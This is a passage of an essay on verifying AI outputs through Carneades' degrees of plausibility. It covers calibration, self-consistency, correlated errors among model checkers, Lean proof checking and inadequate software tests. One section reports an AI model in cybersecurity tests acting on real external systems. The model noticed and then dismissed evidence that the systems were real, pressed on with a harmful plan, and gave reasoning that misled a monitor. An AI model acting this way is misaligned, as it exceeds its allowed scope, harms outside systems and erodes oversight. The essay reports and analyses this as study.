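Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that Epistemia persists even when outputs are accurate and calibrated, because a finished answer lets people skip the evaluation. These results don't address that argument, and no measurement of error could refute it, since it isn't a claim about error. Carneades would probably have been less troubled by it, because the man who jumps over the rope acts sensibly even though he has hardly evaluated anything. The worry is more serious when a polished answer leads someone to evaluate a grave matter just as little.

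### The son and the father

Augustine raised an older objection in *Against the Academics*, a dialogue he wrote in 386 CE. Cicero had used two Latin terms for what the Academics follow, *probabile* and *verisimile*, and the second means "like the truth". In book 2, Augustine asks his pupil Licentius to imagine a man who sees Licentius' brother and says he looks like their father, though the man has never seen the father. Anyone would think the man a fool. Augustine argues that the Academics are in the same position because they claim to follow what is like the truth while denying that they know the truth.

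Lucullus had already made this complaint in Cicero, but the example makes it harder to evade. One reply is that the complaint depends on Cicero's translation, since the Greek *pithanon* means "persuasive" and doesn't imply resemblance to anything. An impression can persuade someone who has no original to compare it with. This is a fair defence of the word, but Carneades' claim that vivid impressions are mostly true still needs evidence that such impressions have usually turned out to be true.

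Measuring calibration produces a record of how often a model is right at a given level of stated confidence. Suppose the stranger picks out a hundred boys who he thinks look like the father, and neighbours who know the father agree about seventy of them. The stranger can now put some trust in his opinion of the next boy, even though he still hasn't seen the father. In the same way, a clerk with the paper invoices can check 1,000 entries that the model marked as 90 percent sure. If 700 are right, the firm can treat the next such entry as about 70 percent likely to be right without checking the invoice.

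This works only if the next entry is like the ones the clerk checked. The neighbours' verdicts give no reason to trust what the stranger says about another man's sons.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, even though the test topics did not appear in the training questions.

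That average combined different results for arithmetic and medicine. In arithmetic, the new topics closely resembled the old ones, and the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy. In medicine, where the new topics were further from the old, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy but at 0.94 with how strongly it favoured one option over the rest, whether or not that option was correct. When it consistently gave the same wrong answer, it often predicted success. Training had made its predictions a good guide to likely errors on topics similar to the old ones, but on less similar topics they mostly reflected how consistently it gave the same answer.

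Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, then let it work on them for about three weeks. They excluded thirteen problems that were already solved or badly posed. The model's average stated chance of success on the remaining 87 was 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

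Some of this gap probably comes from the design, because the model chose problems for which its own estimates were high, and a list chosen that way will contain many overestimates. It might also have solved a few more with more time, but it would have needed about six times as many solutions to justify its estimates.

The order of the estimates was more useful than their size, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems the model gave at least a 75 percent chance, it solved four, and of the other 70 it solved five. With only nine successes these figures are rough, but a mathematician short of time would have done better to start with the problems the model rated most likely. This was discovered because a computer could check the proofs, and nobody could have known it beforehand from the model's record on textbook exercises.

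A firm that starts to receive invoices from a new supplier can deal with the problem by having the clerk check some of the new entries. If 70 out of 100 are right, the true rate is probably between 60 and 78 percent, which is precise enough for many purposes. This remedy requires a clerk who can find the right answers. Nobody can check even a sample of forecasts about the next century, so Augustine's objection applies to them in full. A model may still assign 90 percent to one such forecast and rank it above another, but no one has seen the truth that the forecasts are supposed to resemble.

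## Second degree: an output that nothing else contradicts

At Carneades' second degree, a person compares an impression with the others that come with it and trusts it more if none of them conflicts. An AI output usually comes with little to compare it with. The wrong total of 1,750 in the firm's accounts comes with a supplier's name and a date, but both would look the same if the total were right. Whoever checks the output therefore has to gather other material for comparison, which can come from further answers by the same model, from other models, or from documents.

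A comparison is informative only if a wrong output would probably have produced a different result. A single run in the heat could cause four of the doctor's five signs of fever, and several AI answers can likewise agree because they share a cause.

### Asking the same model again

Software usually picks each piece of a model's text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A method called self-consistency uses this variation. A program sends the model one question many times, say 50, and the model writes out its reasoning each time. The program counts only the final answers and returns the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to raise accuracy. Developers have since also used the count to measure confidence. If 46 of the 50 answers agree, they may accept the answer without checking it further.

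Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this second use. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course put hard questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Higher agreement was weakly correlated with more correct answers for every model and question set, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

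The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On 77 percent of the science entries, at least 80 percent of its samples gave the same answer, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 28 percent of its high-agreement cases when it reasoned step by step. Neither model was trained to reason at length, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Anthropic's newer Claude models. Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers than Sonnet 4.6, but 36 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent of Sonnet's. Ding suggests that later training concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

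Some of the agreement depended on the option letters rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56 percent of them. Shuffling the options could make the method more informative because it changes something that an error might depend on, while fifty identical requests vary only the random choices. Similarly, fifty readings of one smudged scan may all give 1,750, while a single reading of a sharper scan may give 1,570.

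Another approach is to ask a model about claims that can't all be true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a model accepts both, it has made a mistake, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. But a model that accepts only the second claim is just as wrong, and the check misses the error because the model hasn't contradicted itself. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently makes the check less useful, because nearly all the remaining errors are consistent.

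### A second opinion

A second model can answer the question from scratch, and a program can compare the two answers. Alternatively, the second model can read the first model's answer and judge it. This checks the reasoning as well as the result, but persuasive reasoning may mislead the second model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied verdicts with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. One model, the solver, wrote a solution. Another, the verifier, read the problem and the solution, reasoned about them and answered "correct" or "incorrect". If the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution, the improvement approaches

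gain = (share of accepted solutions that are right) − (share of all solutions that are right).

Suppose the solver is right 80 times in 100, and the verifier passes 95 percent of right solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier then accepts 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so 95 percent of the accepted solutions are right, up from 80 percent before the check.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family (related models from one developer), and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written. Across families, the gain was smaller when the solver's solutions were more similar to the verifier's own.

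Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is partly because these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73 percent from DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Checking brought larger gains in logic and mathematics, where an answer can be much easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku. Checking a fact from memory takes about the same knowledge as recalling it, so a second model that doesn't know the fact is little help.

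Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing model families. They had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method of measurement, mixing families raised that rate slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. These judgments came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so the results might differ for written verdicts.

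Their formula explains how the correlation can fall so far for so little benefit. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

rate at which both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 9.8 percent of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each checker improves to accept only 15 percent of false claims, it falls to 6.8 percent. A good checker from the same family can therefore be more useful than a mediocre one from another.

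Model family probably matters more when a checker reads an argument than when it judges a bare statement, which would reconcile the two findings. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the verifier read solutions that it or another model had written, and it was lenient towards reasoning like its own. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, neither model had written the claims it judged.

### How often models make the same mistake

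If two models both miss a four-option question and choose among the three wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models from a set of 71 were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Among 349 models answering mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a more accurate model as the checker may therefore not solve the problem.

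*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

Exam questions may exaggerate the problem, since exam writers design the wrong options to be tempting. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is usually about 0.1 to 0.3.

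Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

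All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9 percent. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 72 percent of all items. A few of the errors are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which those people disagreed.

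An average over pairs of checkers can still hide the worst cases. Suppose three checkers each pass 20 of the same 100 wrong outputs, and each pair has four of those passes in common, which is the overlap expected from two independent checkers. All three might pass the same four wrong outputs, or there might be none that all three pass.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for errors shared by all 67 models in a pool from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. Whatever the rate, a vote that chooses among the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong.

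### Looking it up

Documents can help with such errors because they may contain information that none of the models has. Software divides the output into separate claims and searches a collection of documents for passages about each one. A program or a model then decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For the invoice, the software might look up the firm's purchase order, find a total of 1,570 and send the entry to a clerk. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that, for its 15 models, improvement has to come from better models or from tying answers to sources, not from a vote.

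Retrieval can miss the relevant passage, or the comparing model can misread it. Documents can also share an error, as when ten websites repeat one mistaken press release. A purchase order is good evidence about an invoice because someone wrote it earlier and for another purpose, but a payment record that the firm's software generated from the wrong entry would agree with that entry despite the error.

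The documents may also not contradict an output only because they don't cover its subject. An invented court case, for example, doesn't contradict anything in a law library because the library has no record of it. For a claim like this, the checker has to require a matching record, which is stricter than Sextus' condition that none of the accompanying impressions appears false.

### What three passes are worth

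Take 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right. Three checkers each pass 95 percent of right outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones. If they err independently, all three pass

800 × 0.95³ ≈ 686 right outputs and 200 × 0.2³ = 1.6 wrong ones.

An output with three passes therefore has a chance of 686 / 687.6 of being right, or about 99.8 percent. It started at 80.

Now suppose that 20 of the 200 wrong outputs contain a mistake that all three checkers share, so all three pass them. Each checker still passes 20 percent of wrong outputs overall, so it passes one in nine of the other 180. On average, only about a quarter of an output from those 180 passes all three checks, but all 20 shared errors do. The chance that an output with three passes is right falls to 686 / 706, or about 97 percent. One accepted output in 35 is wrong, compared with one in 430 if the checkers were independent.

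More checkers don't remove the shared errors:

| Checkers, all of which pass the output | Chance it is right if errors are independent | Chance it is right if 10% of wrong outputs fool every checker | Right outputs that get every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 97.0% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 86% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96.0% | 60% |

The third column peaks at three checkers and then falls. Each additional checker refuses another 5 percent of the right outputs, while the 20 shared errors keep passing and so make up a growing share of the outputs that pass. Even if no checker ever refused a right output, the figure could not exceed 800 / 820, or 97.6 percent.

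Michael Huemer, a philosopher, gives the condition that explains the peak in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 article. Huemer writes about witnesses, but it applies equally to checkers. A further pass raises the chance that an output is right only if

P(passes again | passed so far, right) > P(passes again | passed so far, wrong).

In the example, a right output always has a 95 percent chance of passing the next checker. A wrong output that has passed one checker has a 56 percent chance of passing the second, so the second pass is good evidence that an output is right. A wrong output that has passed two has a 91 percent chance of passing the third, so the third pass adds very little evidence. Nearly every wrong output that has passed three contains the shared mistake and has a 99 percent chance of passing the fourth, so the fourth pass is slight evidence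 that the output is wrong.

A different kind of checker would be more useful than a fourth checker of the same kind. Suppose a search of the purchase orders also passes 95 percent of correct outputs but catches 15 of the 20 shared errors. An output that passes this search and the first three checkers is correct about 99.2 percent of the time.

Nobody knows the 10 percent figure in advance, and nobody can learn it from the checkers' agreement. Someone has to sample the unanimously approved outputs and find out by other means how many are wrong, as the clerk does with the paper invoices.

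### Witnesses who agree

According to coherentism in philosophy, beliefs become justified by supporting one another, without resting on a foundation of beliefs that need no support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* follows the philosopher C. I. Lewis in comparing this to witnesses in court whose stories agree. Each story might be too weak to decide the case, but together they can lead to a verdict. The entry also gives the standard objection that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any contact with reality, and a rival set that contradicts it can fit together just as well.

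In the early 2000s Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, proved that on any measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets of claims is not always more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. This counts against a more modest position that coherentists might retreat to. A review of Olsson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the theorem "his most dramatic result" and notes that it relies on several assumptions that seem reasonable.

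Huemer assumes that the sources report independently of one another, given the facts, and that coherence depends only on what the claims say. He takes "other things being equal" to mean that the sources are equally reliable and that the two sets of claims are equally likely beforehand to be entirely true.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trouble arises. Two sets, A and B, each contain three claims, and three witnesses report on each set. Before anyone reports, the chances are:

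| How many of the three claims are true | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly two | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly one | 10% | 60% |
| None | 50% | 10% |

Each witness always affirms a true claim and sometimes affirms a false one. Suppose they affirm false claims 10 percent of the time, and all three witnesses affirm. The chance that set A is entirely true is now

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1³) ≈ 90 percent,

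and the same calculation gives about 93 percent for set B. If the witnesses affirm false claims half the time, the order reverses, with about 52 percent for A and 48 percent for B. The claims haven't changed, so a measure that looks only at their content must rank the sets the same way in both situations. Whichever set it ranks higher, it is wrong in one of them.

Huemer argues that a coherentist can reject each of the assumptions. The sources need not be fully independent, as long as they meet the weaker condition about further passes. "Other things being equal" also fails to hold in a case like this one, because the claims in set B start out individually more likely, at 47 percent on average against 37 percent for set A. The proofs would no longer work if they also had to hold the chance of each individual claim equal.

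The remaining objection bears most directly on AI checks. Suppose two witnesses independently make the same statement, or one witness makes it twice. The content is identical in both cases, but only the first gives much extra reason to believe it. Self-consistency is uncomfortably close to the second. A table of 50 matching answers looks the same whether they come from one model, from 50 models with similar training, or from 50 clerks who each read the paper invoice. Judging how strongly the agreement supports the answer requires knowing how the answers were produced.

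The theorem is less of a problem for Carneades than for a strict coherentist, because he applied the second degree only to impressions that were already plausible and did not expect agreement to create credibility from nothing. If vivid impressions are mostly true, several independent ones that agree deserve more trust than one. The ancient reports leave open how a person would know that the impressions were independent.

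### Right answers that get refused

Menelaus rejected the real Helen because she conflicted with something he already believed. A checker that compares outputs with accepted answers can reject a correct output for the same reason, and several studies give an idea of how often this happens.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tested self-consistency on trivia questions, withholding an answer when a model's repeated attempts disagreed. Without the check, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 79.9 percent of the questions correctly and 14.8 percent wrongly. The check cut wrong answers to 2.1 percent of the questions but also withheld correct answers to 21.5 percent, or about 1.7 correct answers for every wrong one it removed.

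The check withheld many more right answers with some models than with others. With Gemma-2-9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0 to 11.3 percent, and the check withheld right answers on only 4.4 percent of the questions. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it withheld right answers on 40.6 percent, so the model answered only 14.8 percent of all questions correctly. Altinisik and colleagues also trained models to question their own answers before giving them. After one version of this training, Llama-3.1-8B withheld right answers on only 6.1 percent of the questions, but its wrong answers fell only to 10.1 percent.

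These refusals concern answers that a model could not reproduce reliably, and few of them surprised anyone else. A study by Kim and colleagues is closer to the case of Menelaus. They used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. That model underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a better model is right on the same 80 and on 10 more. The judge rejects those 10 extra answers. Both models are wrong on the last 10 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 6 of them, the judge accepts those 6. The better model therefore scores 86 instead of 90, a difference of only 4 points, even though the judge rejected every answer that could have corrected its own.

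Human answer keys can cause the same trouble. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models gave the same answer, D, to a science question whose official answer is B. Ding counts the models as wrong but warns that a few of the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed. Comparing the answers cannot show whether the models share a misconception or have the correct answer.

False rejection matters most when someone uses AI to find new things. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 claims that contradict current textbooks, and 50 of them are true. A checker that rejects them all is right 95 percent of the time but discards every discovery. A firm that uses AI to copy invoices could accept such a checker, since a clerk can look at an odd entry. A laboratory would do better to test a claim that conflicts with the textbooks than to reject it.

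### Noticing a conflict and carrying on

In Carneades' scheme, a person who notices a conflict trusts the impression less and so becomes less willing to act on it. An AI system, however, can detect a conflict and continue anyway.

Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a closer examination of one model, Claude Mythos 5, investigators showed each result it had received from its tools to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in its written reasoning in three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. Elsewhere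 it described the results as part of a simulation or didn't raise the question.

In one of the three cases, the model wrote that a protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. The man in the dark room also thought of a reason to discount what he saw, but he then used the stick to check. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

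The investigators also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following that plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

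The timing of reminders also mattered. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity made it more likely to keep going. Other models graded the replays, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between conditions.

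A second checker can fail in the same way if it reads the first model's explanation. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which examines written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the argument that the surroundings were simulated. Monitors that can block an action in progress reliably caught the behaviour in later tests.

The copies that saw each result in isolation recognised the signs of reality far more often than the model did mid-task. This suggests giving a checker the evidence without the model's account of it, and letting the checker halt the action. But such a checker would miss some conflicts, because a result can look ordinary until someone compares it with an earlier one.

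## Third degree where a machine can run the test

Carneades' third degree includes both examining the conditions of an impression, such as the light, and testing the object itself, for example by prodding it with a stick. Sextus doesn't separate these checks, but separating them helps with AI outputs because they need different tools and miss different errors.

Software can check both the conditions and the object for the invoice total that a model copied as 1,750. To examine the conditions, it can confirm that the scan belongs to the right supplier, that no page is missing and that the text-reading tool finished without an error. To test the object, it can add up the items on the invoice. If they are 900 and 670, the total should be 1,570 and the entry is wrong, even if the scan was clean. The total can also match the items when the scan is of another firm's invoice.

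In some fields a machine can do nearly all of both jobs:

| Output | Examining the conditions | Testing the object |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Is the background library genuine? Has anyone added an assumption? Are the checkers up to date? | A small program rechecks every step |
| A computer program | Do the tests run on the right version of the code, and do they fail when the fix is absent? | The tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones |
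| A legal citation | Does the database cover this court? Does it hold the decision itself or only a summary? | A search finds the case and compares the quoted words |

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals 0. These zeros determine in detail how the prime numbers thin out. Some of them lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It fills about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, so no referee could read it, but it is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step.

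In Lean, only the kernel checks proofs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as a small trusted component. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs and fill in routine steps, and it may use any method, including a language model's guesses. The kernel then checks the result against a fixed set of logical rules. Given "every even number above 2 is composite, and 10 is an even number above 2, so 10 is composite", it confirms that the conclusion has a form the rules allow. It accepts a theorem only if every step passes, all the way back to the axioms. A bad idea of Claude's, or a bug elsewhere in Lean, should therefore lead the kernel to reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem.

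The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Much of the work went into checking the conditions under which the proof was verified. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) at MIT compared 8,322 files of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. If someone had altered the library's definition of the zeta function, the kernel would still have approved the steps, but they would have been about a different function.

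Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a hidden gap, because any theorem that relies on "sorry", Lean's keyword for postponing a step, has an extra axiom in its list.

Lean files can also run code while Lean processes them, and an attacker could use that code to try to tamper with the checker. The communities therefore ran the kernel checks on an exported file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains the finished proof and can't run code.

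Two programs tested the object. Lean's kernel checked all 175,187 files and rejected nothing. Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the theorems depend. This took 28 minutes in Sutherland's run.

A few checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof. Lean came bundled with versions of two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A more recent version of con-leche accepted it. Another checker reached its default step limit on five files and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. A pipeline that treated anything short of acceptance as a failure would have rejected a correct proof because of the checkers' limitations.

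### The Collatz "disproof"

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces the error to a missing check. In certain nested definitions, an argument that nothing else used was dropped before the kernel had checked it. An author could put an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

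Nanoda did check that spot. But a copy that was one week out of date had an unrelated bug, and the false proof used the sort of expression there that this copy let through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Bugs in two programs by different people would rarely let the same false proof through by accident, but someone can deliberately write a proof that exploits both, so the date of each checker's last update is one of the conditions to examine. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless a person asked it to.

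Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post critical of Lean's design, is harsher. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with one of OpenAI's AI systems had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. The two reports are compatible because the later mistakes were found by deliberately searching for bugs, not by checking a theorem that someone had put forward. Independent checkers had shown that they could catch kernel errors, but there was still no known case of one doing so for such a theorem.

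By November there was also a stronger kind of checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still make that program behave incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, as con-ron, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to exist in two unrelated compilers to do any harm.

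This doesn't quite end the series of checks on checks, because Lean's official kernel, the program in doubt, checked the proof about con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and helped Rubinstein and Sutherland run their checks, which is uncomfortably like one witness testifying several times. But Bailey's checker and the official kernel have separate origins, anyone can rerun the published scripts, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same export. Any of these checks could fail, but Carneades' third degree never required an infallible one, and by late November it was hard to name a remaining condition that was at all likely to be wrong.

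### The right theorem

A kernel cannot check what anyone meant by a statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and leaves the second question to people. It also advises readers to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, has a two-line example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The statement becomes false if it is written in Lean for "natural numbers", because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

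That slip makes the statement too strong to prove, and sooner or later a failed attempt would lead someone to the zero. Slips that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis in effect required two primes whose sum, minus the target, gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 meet that requirement for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true. Anyone who tries the target 20 can see that the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture, because 3 and 3 satisfy it without adding up to 20.

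The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, in ordinary notation, is

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start from 0. Without it, the formula would also exclude s = 0, but its meaning would not change, because ζ(0) is −1/2 and so 0 is not a zero of the function. Forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 makes the statement of Fermat's theorem false but would have been harmless here, and it takes someone who knows the mathematics to tell.

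This statement has other safeguards. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote it for Mathlib before the proof existed, so Claude could not shape it to suit the proof. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes, and faulty definitions would probably have obstructed that proof. Number theorists have read the statement closely, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement.

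Other theorems are much harder to state. Xena reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom has proved in Lean, the crucial definitions take about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence that the statement isn't too strong, but no evidence that it isn't too weak.

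Sometimes the Lean code that accompanies a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the results, and this is true of about 38 of them. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily assume the file verifies the result in the title.

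A written argument can also differ from its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By the usual standard, an AI has successfully translated a written proof into Lean if Lean accepts the result, even if the AI replaced a faulty step with a sound one. The written argument may then contain an error that the Lean file doesn't, but the theorem is still true if the Lean file states it correctly.

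The Lean files for the Riemann hypothesis came first, and the written explanation is still incomplete. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the hypothesis was true before most of them could explain why. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages but still assumed thirteen hypotheses without full proof. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed the checks of all six kernels.

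A machine can check a formal proof from the axioms to the last line. The remaining risk is that the proof is valid but proves something other than what its readers think it does.

### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests usually cover less than a proof, because they try only the inputs that somebody chose. Each test runs the program on an input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite passes if every result matches.

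*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug that a test suite can miss. An AI agent had to extend a small programming language so that users could overwrite the items of a list in a chosen order, including backwards. The agent's code copied the new items across one at a time. It passed the official tests, which always took the new items from a separate list. But it fails when a user overwrites the list [10, 20, 30] backwards with itself, which should give [30, 20, 10]. The code first copies 10 into the last place, which gives [10, 20, 10]. This erases the 30 before the code can copy it into the first place, so the list stays at [10, 20, 10].

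Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 attempts by AI agents that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). One AI agent read each task's requirements, looked for any that the attempt might have missed and wrote new tests for them. It kept a new test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent removed tests for anything the task did not require. Of the audited attempts, 1,545 (34.4 percent) failed at least one of the remaining tests. The success rate across all 8,862 attempts, including those that had failed the official tests, fell from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

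The audit also examined the conditions of the original tests by running those tests on the old code with no fix in place. A test that passes there can't show whether the agent's fix works.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source projects. They deliberately wrote plausible but wrong repairs and strengthened the tests until those repairs failed. The new tests rejected about 20 percent of the top 30 agents' repairs that had passed the old tests, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

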